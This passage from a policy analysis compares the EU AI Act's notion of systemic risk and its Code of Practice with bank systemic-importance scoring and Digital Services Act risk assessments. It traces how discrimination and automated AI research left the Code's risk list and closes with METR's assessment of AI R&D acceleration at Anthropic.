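| Complexity | 3.75% of privately traded derivatives, 4% of hard-to-value assets, 4% of securities held for trading or sale | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | 0.75% of foreign claims, 0.5% of foreign liabilities | 62.5 |

The average is 282.5, which rounds to 283. Banks that score at least 130 count as globally systemic, and the Committee sorts them into "buckets" 100 points wide. A score of 283 falls into the second bucket (230 to 329), so the bank must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. This lets its shareholders absorb more losses. Without the cap on substitutability, the bank would score 350 and need 2%. The Committee introduced the cap because substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting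 more than it had intended.

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It contains 29 banks, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one. Changes in complexity had the largest effect on scores.

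Supervisors can depart from the score, for example to add a bank below the cutoff, but the Basel Committee expects this to be rare and requires verifiable evidence. A home supervisor must give stronger reasons to seek a lower capital requirement for a bank than to seek a higher one. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

By design, the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A very safe bank and a reckless one get the same score if their market shares are the same. The AI Act, by contrast, defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

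### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies and their staff, was the 16th-largest bank in the United States. My Central Oregon's *Silicon Valley Bank collapse* reports that a run on it began on Wednesday 8 March 2023 and customers had withdrawn $42 billion by the end of Thursday. The bank failed on Friday. On Sunday, New York's regulators closed a second lender, Signature Bank.

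Silicon Valley Bank scored far below the cutoff for a globally systemic bank. The Basel Committee's data page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists the banks in the scoring sample and any others with exposures above €200 billion. Silicon Valley Bank is on neither list for the end of 2021, so its exposures were presumably no higher than that. The sample's exposures totalled €98,475 billion, which would give the bank a size score of about 20 at most. To reach the cutoff of 130 overall, it would have had to average almost 160 in the other four categories, including cross-border activity. That is hardly plausible for a bank with its size and customers.

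Yet within days the US authorities treated its failure as a systemic risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The law makes an exception if following this rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and other action would avoid or reduce the harm. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must first recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary then decides whether it applies after consulting the president, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

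All of them had agreed by Sunday evening. In a joint statement, the Treasury, Fed and FDIC (2023) announced that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have access to all their money on Monday morning, and that Signature's depositors would also be repaid in full. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) reports the FDIC's estimate that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors at the two banks would otherwise have borne.

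Official reviews put more weight on contagion than on size. GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review from 2023, notes that both banks were among the 30 largest in the country, but that the authorities justified the exception by the risk of contagion. GAO's fuller review in 2025 concluded that the decision had probably helped to prevent further instability. Financial conditions worsened sharply just after the failures, and most seemed to have stabilised by the end of the month. GAO could not observe what would have happened without the guarantee, so this evidence supports the authorities' judgement but does not prove it.

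The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed both the bank's managers and its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew larger and more complex. Zahn (2023) reports that the review also faulted the Fed for failing to anticipate the systemic threat. The review contains little about the speed of the run because its analysis covers events only up to 8 March, before most of the money had left.

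The Basel method measures how a bank's failure would affect the global economy, while US authorities were concerned with their own economy. The IMF, BIS and FSB had also distinguished assessments made in normal times from decisions made in a crisis. The case still shows a limit of scoring by market share, because none of the 13 indicators measures how quickly depositors can leave or whether the customers of similar banks will panic too. Officials considered those dangers under an open-ended legal test, but only once the run was under way.

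### Bank regulation and the AI Act compared

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk and the financial one both require large-scale harm and an effect on the internal market, and the idea of a problem that spreads is central to both. Financial distress typically passes from one institution to another through debts or fear, whereas the AI Act requires that harm be able to spread along the value chain. Companies that build on the same model can run into trouble at once even if they have no dealings with each other, much like the small banks that fail together because they hold the same assets.

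The AI rules have no equivalent of the Basel Committee's measurements of interconnectedness. The Code mentions cascading harm, but no one has to count how many hospitals or payment firms depend on a particular model. A bank regulator would also ask how easily thousands of businesses could switch to another model if the one they relied on became unavailable, but none of the Code's nine characteristics directly covers the lack of substitutes.

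Nobody scores the risks, either. The Act's computing threshold is used to classify models, not risks. There is a case for not using a formula, since the IMF, BIS and FSB had worried that one could be gamed or give false precision. But they expected public authorities to use their judgement instead, whereas under the Code a company decides whether an unlisted risk from its own model is systemic.

Bank regulation also has more checks on such decisions than the Code does. Large banks must publish the figures behind their scores, so outsiders can recalculate them. US law requires the GAO to review every use of the systemic-risk exception and report to Congress. A signatory's Model Report is confidential.

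Unlike the Basel score, the Code covers speed, but only as supporting evidence. A danger like the run on Silicon Valley Bank would clearly have "high velocity", one of the Code's contributing characteristics.

The financial definitions have no equivalent of the specificity test. If bank regulators counted a danger as systemic only when it was specific to the most sophisticated banks, a run by depositors would probably not qualify, since it is one of the oldest ways for a bank to fail and can happen to a simple bank as easily as to a complex one. The US authorities asked how much harm would follow if they did not act, and did not have to ask whether the threat was new or unique to advanced banks.

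### Borrowing or analogy?

Financial regulators borrowed from one another. The ESRB's regulation contains a sentence almost identical to one by the IMF, BIS and FSB, which states that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure can be systemically important "to some degree". The FSB acknowledges that it used the Basel Committee's method. American regulators also proposed the same five categories, each weighted at 20% (Federal Register, 2015).

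The evidence that the AI Act borrowed from finance is much weaker. Neither Article 3(65) nor recital 110 mentions the ESRB or the scoring of banks. The shared term and the concern with spread suggest an influence but do not establish one. The reference to the Union market may come instead from the Act's legal basis or, as Hacker and colleagues also suggest, from its roots in product safety. The similarity between "contributing factors" and "contributing characteristics" could easily be a coincidence.

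Most of the connection between financial and AI regulation comes from scholars who compare the two. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Keller and co-authors and by Kutterer, who suggest that the AI Act's concepts of risk mostly apply below the level of the whole system. These scholars see the new "systemic" label as more about precaution under uncertainty than about known threats to the stability of a defined system. Hacker and colleagues also cite Palumbo, who worries that the AI rules have a weaker democratic basis than financial regulation, which has relatively explicit mandates and indicators.

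Hacker and colleagues argue that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research in finance, which focuses on how the parts of a system interact. This is a strong argument about what the law should cover, but not evidence of where the definition came from. Financial practice differs less from this approach than financial research does, because the Basel Committee also scores banks one at a time. The AI Act's drafters also had a more recent precedent in EU law than banking, since the Digital Services Act of 2022 already used the term "systemic risk" for online platforms.

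## The Digital Services Act: an earlier duty to find systemic risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Like the Code, it requires companies to look for systemic risks in their own products. The largest services have published their findings since late 2024, so their reports are the best evidence so far of how companies handle a broad duty to identify risks.

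### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duty applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 requires them to identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

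Each assessment must cover four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content, including illegal goods and services
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and consumer protection
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

Companies must also consider what increases or reduces these risks, such as content moderation, advertising, deliberate manipulation and recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees). Under Article 35, they must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Each year, they must pay for an independent audit of their compliance. They must send their assessments and audits to the Commission and a national regulator, and publish them. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according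 to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

The four groups are a minimum, according to Hacker and colleagues and to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a study from a Berlin research institute. The DSA, like the Code, therefore combines a fixed list with room for other risks. But the DSA does not define "systemic risk", and it has no equivalent of Measure 2.1, the Code's procedure for deciding whether an unlisted risk qualifies.

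The DSA needs such a procedure less because its four groups of risks cover far more than the Code's four specified risks. For example, every very large platform must assess the risk of discrimination, whereas a signatory of the Code can consider that risk and conclude that it is not systemic.

### Severity in recital 79 and in the Code

Recital 79 of the DSA advises companies to consider a risk's probability and severity when judging its significance. They could ask, for example, whether the harm would affect many people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. These factors overlap with three of the Code's nine characteristics.

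| The Code's characteristic | Nearest factor in recital 79 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | None | The DSA applies whatever technology a service uses |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Large number of people affected | The DSA requires no effect on the market |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | None | The DSA is concerned with spread among users |
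| Capability-dependent | None | |
| Reach-dependent | Large number of people affected | The Code considers whether the risk grows with the number of users; the recital counts everyone harmed, including non-users |
| High velocity | None | Recital 80 refers to content that spreads quickly and widely |
| Compounding or cascading | None | |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Irreversibility; difficulty of restoring the earlier situation | The Code combines the recital's two factors |
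| Asymmetric impact | None | |

Only the entry on reversal matches closely. The Code's nine characteristics don't include probability, although signatories estimate it after identifying a risk.

Companies also use the two sets of criteria for different purposes. A platform uses the factors in recital 79 to rate a risk it has to assess anyway, and a low rating can justify lighter measures. A platform that considers discrimination a minor problem still has to publish an assessment that covers it, so outsiders can object. A signatory, by contrast, uses the Code's characteristics to decide whether to assess an unlisted risk at all.

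The factors in recital 79 are suggestions, and companies have followed them unevenly. Watolla describes how four companies break down severity. X and Google include whether a harm can be remedied, while Meta and TikTok leave this out and consider the kind of harm and who suffers it. Companies could also follow the Code's contributing characteristics unevenly, since these have no fixed weights either.

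### What the platforms reported

Watolla examined the first two rounds of reports from social media platforms, with examples from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok and X. Very few of the companies define systemic risk, and those that do stay close to the wording of the DSA. X describes itself as one of many services that "bad actors" can misuse. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to the users who misuse its service, even though Article 34 also covers risks from a service's own design.

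The companies' ratings are hard to compare. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. Pinterest rates illegal content as a medium risk that its controls reduce to low. Before countermeasures, Facebook puts child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and breaches of intellectual property in tier 2. After countermeasures, it puts all three in tier 2. It is therefore unclear whether Pinterest's "medium" is a higher or lower risk than Facebook's tier 4, or why three such different problems get the same final rating.

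The reports also vary in how much they reveal about the service. The European Board for Digital Services quotes Booking.com's warning that ill-intentioned users might promote illegal products or offer unlicensed accommodation. That warning could apply to almost any website with listings. Facebook's report is more specific, describing how people who trade in child abuse material use code words such as "chicken soup" and move their conversations to other services to avoid detection.

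Every year, the Board and the Commission must also publish a report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. They published the first in November 2025. The 48-page report drew on data from the platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* lists risks to mental health and to minors, and the effects of generative AI, among its main findings. Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) concluded that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems more than two years after the law came into force.

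Watolla criticises the first report for following the DSA's four groups in order without examining which risks occur most often or how they differ between countries, and for rarely making clear which company or organisation raised a particular concern. These criticisms seem fair. Watolla's claim that the report covers only harms that have already happened is less convincing, because the sentence quoted as evidence reads that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which suggests the opposite.

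The second report, from July 2026, covers 23 platforms and two search engines. It still does not assess whether companies complied with the law or single out any countermeasure as good practice. But the European Board for Digital Services included risks that the companies had not identified if several independent experts had corroborated them. The Code has no equivalent public record where outsiders can add a risk that companies have missed.

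### Did any platform find a new risk?

No published assessment that the Board or Watolla describes clearly shows a platform finding a systemic risk that nobody had prompted it to look for. The closest to a new category is Meta's "Deceptive and Misleading", which Watolla calls a notable exception. It covers content and behaviour meant to deceive or defraud users, usually for personal gain. But fraud is generally illegal and harms consumers, so it already belongs to two of the DSA's groups. Giving it a separate heading may well have been useful, but Meta did not discover a new kind of risk.

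Instagram's 2025 report is a better example of a company noticing a recent development. The European Board for Digital Services quotes the report as listing "new and emerging trends" in sexual exploitation, including apps that make photographs of two people appear to show them kissing and tools that make people look undressed. Instagram treated these as new ways of causing a harm that the DSA already required it to assess.

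The first yearly report widened the group on public debate to include the treatment of public figures, and false information during crises and disasters. According to Watolla, the Board attributed these additions to "several" companies and civil society organisations without naming them. A company may have raised one of these risks first, but readers cannot check this. Companies may also leave confidential information out of the published versions of their reports.

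The breadth of the DSA's four risk groups partly explains the lack of new categories. Almost any new harm on a social network involves illegality, rights, public debate or well-being, so a company can record it under an existing group. The Code's four specified risks are far narrower, so signatories will miss more if they mostly work through the list, as the platforms do.

### How generative AI entered the reports

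Generative AI, which produces text, images, video or sound, appears in the reports mainly as something that worsens existing risks. Scott found many references to AI in the first yearly report, but the focus was mostly on recommender systems. In the second, the European Board for Digital Services lists AI systems as a factor in risks involving illegal sales, child abuse material, hate speech, intellectual property, free expression, public health and the protection of minors.

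Some of the examples come from the companies. Marketplaces warned that AI lets fraudsters produce realistic fake reviews in large numbers. Google described how AI could give offenders written instructions for grooming or extorting children. Pornhub listed AI-generated content that depicts illegal acts.

Save the Children Denmark also told the regulators that they might be overlooking the AI tools now built into platforms that children use. A child no longer has to seek out an image generator, because an app the child already has may include one. The Board recorded further concerns about how chatbots affect minors' mental well-being.

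The DSA could cover these developments without amendment because its four groups of risks are defined by harm rather than technology. A platform has to assess fake nude images whether they were made with the latest model, an old one or ordinary photo-editing software. Under the Code, a signatory would have to consider whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, and for many fake images it probably isn't.

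### The fine against Temu

Enforcement has been slow, but on 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, and so failed to diligently identify, analyse and assess the risk of illegal products.

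The Commission gathered some of the missing evidence itself by buying goods anonymously. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed safety checks, and many of the baby toys were dangerous, The Brussels Times reports in *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act*. The fine was then the second issued under the DSA and the largest. According to the European Board for Digital Services, it was also the first decision against a company under the DSA's rules on risk assessment.

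The decision shows that a regulator can treat a superficial search as a breach in its own right. The Code similarly requires signatories to use evidence about their own models as well as general information. But illegal products were already on the DSA's list, and the Commission could buy a charger and test it. It would be much harder to prove that a company should have thought of an unlisted risk, particularly if no one else had thought of it either.

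The case also took 19 months from the start of formal proceedings to the fine, and an AI company would probably release several new models in that time. According to EUbusiness' *EU fines Temu EUR 200m for selling illegal products*, proceedings began in October 2024 and the preliminary findings came in July 2025. After the fine, Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan to fix the problem, and the Board and the Commission then had a month each to respond.

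### Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh on platforms and AI

Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced technology, so a platform's risks can still count as systemic after a competitor builds something better. It also does not require a risk to affect the Union market, even though both laws rest on the same treaty article about the internal market.

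They distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

- One widely used model fails, and the same error appears in many products.
- Several models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data.
- A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces.
- A public authority or financial institution builds a model into its decisions, as when a police force uses predictions based on biased records.

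The AI Act's definition fits the first level best. At the third level, a company that tests only its model may find that the model rarely produces false claims, and a company that assesses only its platform may treat those claims like any other post. Both companies could miss what happens when a recommender system sends the same false claim to millions of people.

Hacker and colleagues therefore propose that AI assessments and platform assessments take account of each other and look for risks that arise only when AI and platforms are combined. They would also separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which companies must act on it. The law could then recognise that an older model creates systemic risk but exempt its developer from the duties, for instance because the company is small.

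Another proposal is that assessments under both laws explicitly cover collective harms, which exceed the sum of harms to individuals. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to the murder of children. The harm to him was serious, but it would not be systemic if such errors were rare. But if AI produced plausible falsehoods on a large scale, people might stop trusting sources of information in general, and correcting individual errors would not easily restore that trust.

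They also include damage to the climate, which they consider systemic under the AI Act because the most advanced models use disproportionately large amounts of energy, especially "reasoning" models, which do more computing before they answer. This is one of their weaker arguments under the current law. A company could reply that the emissions come from the model's electricity use, not from its capabilities, since a more efficient model with the same capabilities would cause less damage.

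The best objection to broadening the concept is the "convergence problem" that Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe in work cited by Hacker and colleagues. Computer scientists, social scientists, engineers and lawyers can all model systemic risks in legitimate but incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between them. Collective harms would make this worse. For example, one company could survey people's trust in information and find no change, while another could count false answers and report an emergency.

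The platforms' reports support this objection, since companies already rate familiar problems on scales that nobody can compare. The four features by which Hacker and colleagues recognise systemic risk have no numerical thresholds either. But keeping the AI Act's narrower definition would not solve the problem, because the dispute over "specific" shows that it is imprecise too. The objection is a reason for regulators to choose common indicators before they add collective harms to the duty. Without them, a broader definition would probably make the reports longer without adding much knowledge.

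### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under this part of the DSA, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day, bringing the total number of designated services to 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Some AI tools were already covered as parts of designated platforms, and X's chatbot Grok was under investigation.

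The designation depended on the number of users. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Commission did not have to show that the model was advanced or had harmed anyone. The additional duties start in January 2027, so it is too early to judge how OpenAI will carry them out.

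It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the search engine's "related systems", which Article 34 also covers. If OpenAI disagrees, it might assess how ChatGPT selects news sources but not the risks when a teenager talks to it about depression for months.

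If the chat function is included, OpenAI will have to assess harms such as damage to minors' mental well-being, whether or not they are specific to advanced models. Researchers will also gain a right to request data to study systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries lead fewer readers to click through to news sites.

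### Reach and capability

The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks depends on how many people use a service, so it covers a popular search engine even if its model is unremarkable. A powerful new model with few users can still come under the AI Act, where the duty depends on capability. OpenAI now has duties under both laws, for ChatGPT as a service and for its most advanced models.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company whose very large platform or search engine contains an AI model should be presumed, to avoid duplication, to have met the Act's corresponding obligations unless "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model. That exception could easily apply to loss of control, which has no obvious place among the DSA's four groups of risks. But somebody has to identify the risk first, and a company that relied on the presumption would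 have less reason to look for it. Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption can work only if the DSA assessment properly considers how AI and platform risks reinforce each other.

Harms that depend on reach can also fall outside both laws. Legislators doubted the DSA's user threshold enough to require an early evaluation of whether it captures the services that give rise to systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). AI makes the problem harder because the threshold applies to each service separately. Suppose 30 companies build companion chatbots on the same model, and each has three million users in the EU. Together they could reach 90 million people, but each would be far below the 45 million threshold. If the chatbots made many users more isolated, the DSA would not require any of the companies to assess the pattern as a systemic risk. The model's provider might have to do so under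 the AI Act, but only if the harm passed the specificity test.

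## Discrimination and automated AI research: two risks that left the list

The Code's drafters had to decide which risks were systemic before any company did. They published three drafts before the final text, with notes on what they had changed and sometimes why. They removed two risks from their list during drafting. Large-scale discrimination became an example that signatories must consider, and automated AI research became a possible cause of another risk.

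### Six risks and an open question

In November 2024 the independent experts who led the drafting published *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which listed six systemic risks. Versions of four are still on the list: cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The two since removed are large-scale illegal discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research and development. The drafters warned that automating this work could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models.

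They also described the nature of systemic risks along eight dimensions: where a risk comes from, who drives it, whether it is intended, whether it has precedents, how its probability compares with its severity, how fast it materialises, how visible it is, and how events unfold. Each dimension had several possible values, such as gradual or sudden for speed, but no value counted as a sign that a risk was systemic. The dimensions could therefore help someone describe a risk but not decide whether it belonged on the list.

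The drafters acknowledged this gap by asking readers what criteria should define a systemic risk. They later turned two of the dimensions into criteria by choosing the more dangerous end of each scale: speed became "high velocity" and the course of events became "compounding or cascading". They dropped visibility, and none of the final nine characteristics gives extra weight to hidden harm. Visibility would have strengthened the case for keeping discrimination on the list. A rejected job applicant rarely learns how the same software treated other people, so a biased model can harm many applicants before anyone notices a pattern.

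### The criteria behind the second list

In December 2024 the same experts published *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which included the considerations they had used to select risks. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as specificity to high-impact capabilities and a significant impact. Four concerned the nature of the risk: speed, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact. The remaining three were practical:

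- **Coverage:** major international frameworks, such as the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, sufficiently recognise the risk.
- **Assessability:** methods for assessing the risk exist or developers can reasonably create them, and the model's provider is in a position to use them.
- **Established practice:** companies, scientists or others have already shown how to assess at least part of the risk.

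These are sensible criteria for a list of risks that every company must assess, since there is little point in requiring an assessment that nobody knows how to carry out. They are much less suitable for finding new risks, because a danger that researchers noticed last month would fail the coverage criterion and probably the established practice criterion, however severe it was. The drafters still encouraged signatories to use all the considerations when looking for risks beyond the list.

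The drafters removed the practical considerations from *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), explaining that these might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances. They did not mention that the considerations put new risks at a disadvantage, but the removal helps such risks. Under the final text, a company has no basis for rejecting a candidate risk merely because no international body has recognised it yet. International recognition still influenced the drafters' own choice of the four specified risks, which Appendix 1.4 of the final Code introduces as "taking into account international approaches".

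Some developers wanted more emphasis on agreement among experts. *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft by Hugging Face, which hosts freely available AI models, objected to defining risks outside an established scientific consensus. That objection is partly persuasive for a compulsory list, but applying it to unlisted risks would conflict with the Code's precautionary principle.

The second and third drafts quoted Article 3(65) of the Act in full, but their considerations for selecting risks left out one of its conditions, the ability to spread along the value chain. The drafters added it in the final text, together with dependence on capability and dependence on reach, which brought the total to nine. Discrimination probably meets the condition on spread more easily than it meets any other essential characteristic, but the drafters had taken discrimination off the list by then.

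| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed risk | Listed risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Listed risk | Part of "loss of human oversight", and a source of risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Example for "potential consideration" | Part of "loss of control", and a source of risk |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Example that signatories "will draw upon" | Possible cause of "loss of control", and a source of risk |

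### Why discrimination left the list

The second draft described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, and excluded deliberate misuse. Its examples were automated decision systems that treat large numbers of people illegally, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products built on them. In the same list, the drafters described manipulation as specific to high-impact capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy, but they made no such claim about discrimination, even though specificity was the first of their published considerations.

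The third draft followed on 11 March, less than 12 weeks after the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination was no longer on it. They also tightened the rule for unlisted risks, so that a company had to select another foreseeable systemic risk only "provided that" it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

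Between December and March, the drafters began giving more weight to specificity, so they could no longer list discrimination without claiming that it was specific to advanced capabilities. The Act's definition had not changed in those 12 weeks, and the drafters cited no new evidence that models had become fairer.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter later defended this emphasis in a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (2025), vice-chair Alexander Zacherl's unofficial online edition. They called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They urged the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". That wording suggests the exclusive reading of the specificity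 test, although it could also cover risks that the best models make much worse. The statement does not bind the Commission or the courts.

The drafters' second reason, given in the notes to the third draft, was that some of the removed risks were serious but better addressed by other laws, including the AI Act's rules on finished systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law) and the DSA. This may be a good reason to keep a compulsory list short, but it has no bearing on whether a risk is systemic. Article 3(65) contains no exception for harms that other laws cover, and cyberattacks are on the list even though they are already crimes. A signatory that decides on this ground that discrimination is not a systemic risk is therefore using a criterion that is not among the Code's nine.

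### The objections

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, disputed both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Its main complaint about the other laws was that they apply to the wrong company. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the AI Act requires the firm to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or through technical information, but the firm may be unable to correct a bias in the model itself. The model's developer can correct the bias but is generally not subject to the high-risk rules. CDT added that the drafts did not require developers to share much information about training data with such firms.

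This is a strong objection to relying on other laws, and it has become stronger since the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools. For now, one of the laws the drafters relied on offers less protection than they expected.

CDT also argued that discrimination can arise from high-impact capabilities. It cited research showing that as models grew larger, they understood African-American English better but could also become more prejudiced against its speakers. This is CDT's most useful argument because here CDT addresses the specificity test directly instead of asking the drafters to relax it. But the research compared larger and smaller models from 2024 or earlier, which many ordinary models have since overtaken, so a company would need to repeat the comparison with current models.

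*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from CDT's European branch, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, challenged another reason, quoting the drafters' explanation that they had adopted a framework "many companies are already using" to make compliance easy. That reason resembles the "established practice" consideration, which the drafters removed in the same draft. The signatories replied that only one of the industry frameworks made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias. If existing practice determines which risks companies must look for, they are likely to keep overlooking the ones they have ignored so far.

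The letter's legal argument is weaker. Article 51 covers models with high-impact capabilities or "an impact deemed equivalent", so, according to the letter, systemic risks need not result from such capabilities. But Article 51 only classifies models, and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) still contains the specificity test.

Some of the critics' concerns influenced the final text, or at least it moved in their direction. In the third draft, discrimination was only for "potential consideration", whereas signatories of the final Code commit to drawing on the examples in Appendix 1.1 when they compile candidate risks. The drafters also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a source of risk. This makes it easier to argue that a violation of rights can come from a model's capabilities as well as its tendencies.

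### Discrimination as a candidate today

A signatory must now assess whether discrimination by its model meets the three essential characteristics. Discrimination can clearly spread along the value chain. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's response to the third draft, its director Gaia Marcus compared general-purpose models to car engines. A model that ranks women's applications lower could carry that bias into every recruitment tool built on it. An effect on the market is also easy to show, even on the narrow economic reading, because unfair hiring and lending directly affect who can work, borrow and trade.

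Specificity is much more doubtful, because weak models discriminate too. Suppose an older model screens one million job applications a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them because of the applicant's ethnic origin. A newer model does so in only 0.5% of cases, but employers trust it more and use it to screen 50 million applications a year. Wrongful rejections then rise from 20,000 to 250,000 a year, despite the lower error rate.

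The developer could say that the increase comes from reach, not capability. A critic could reply that employers would not have handed so many decisions to a less capable model. Article 3(65) does not specify how direct the connection between capability and harm must be, and CDT complained that the third draft required direct cause and effect.

A narrower description of the risk would have a better chance. A very capable model might infer someone's religion, health or ethnic origin from small details of writing style, then treat the person differently without being given that information. A company could test for this by giving several models the same applications, rewritten in different dialects. The risk would pass the specificity test even on the exclusive reading if only the most advanced models recognised the cues and changed their ratings, but it would fail on both readings if less advanced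 models did the same.

Discrimination could also return to a provider's list through incident reports, since serious incidents include breaches of fundamental-rights law. A provider might have to report a case of discrimination that it had never identified as a systemic risk, and then consider it the next time it looks for such risks.

### How automated research became part of loss of control

Automated AI research left the list earlier than discrimination, and its removal drew much less protest. The drafters merged it into "loss of human oversight" in the second draft, describing it as a capability that could greatly accelerate AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. In the third draft they renamed the risk "loss of control" and referred to new models emerging "without adequate risk mitigations". The final description doesn't mention acceleration or unpredictability and only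 includes "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes of losing control.

In the notes to the second draft, the drafters explained that capabilities belong in the analysis of risks and are not risks in themselves, which may explain the merger. The distinction makes sense, because a model that can do AI research may also help to develop safer models or better medicines. To treat automated research as a systemic risk, a company has to specify the harm it would cause.

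Automated AI research could cause harms other than loss of control. If AI doubles the speed of research, a developer may release new models faster than evaluators can test them, customers can adapt to them or legislators can respond. This could happen even if every model followed its instructions. The Code's first draft covered this possibility because it addressed the pace of development, but the final description of loss of control does not clearly cover it.

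### The evidence from Anthropic

In November 2024 the concern was largely about the future. Two years later, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found evidence that the acceleration had begun. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on extensive access to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing staff surveys and internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

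METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If progress had risen from 100 units a year to 200, AI would account for about 80 of the additional 100. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

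The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

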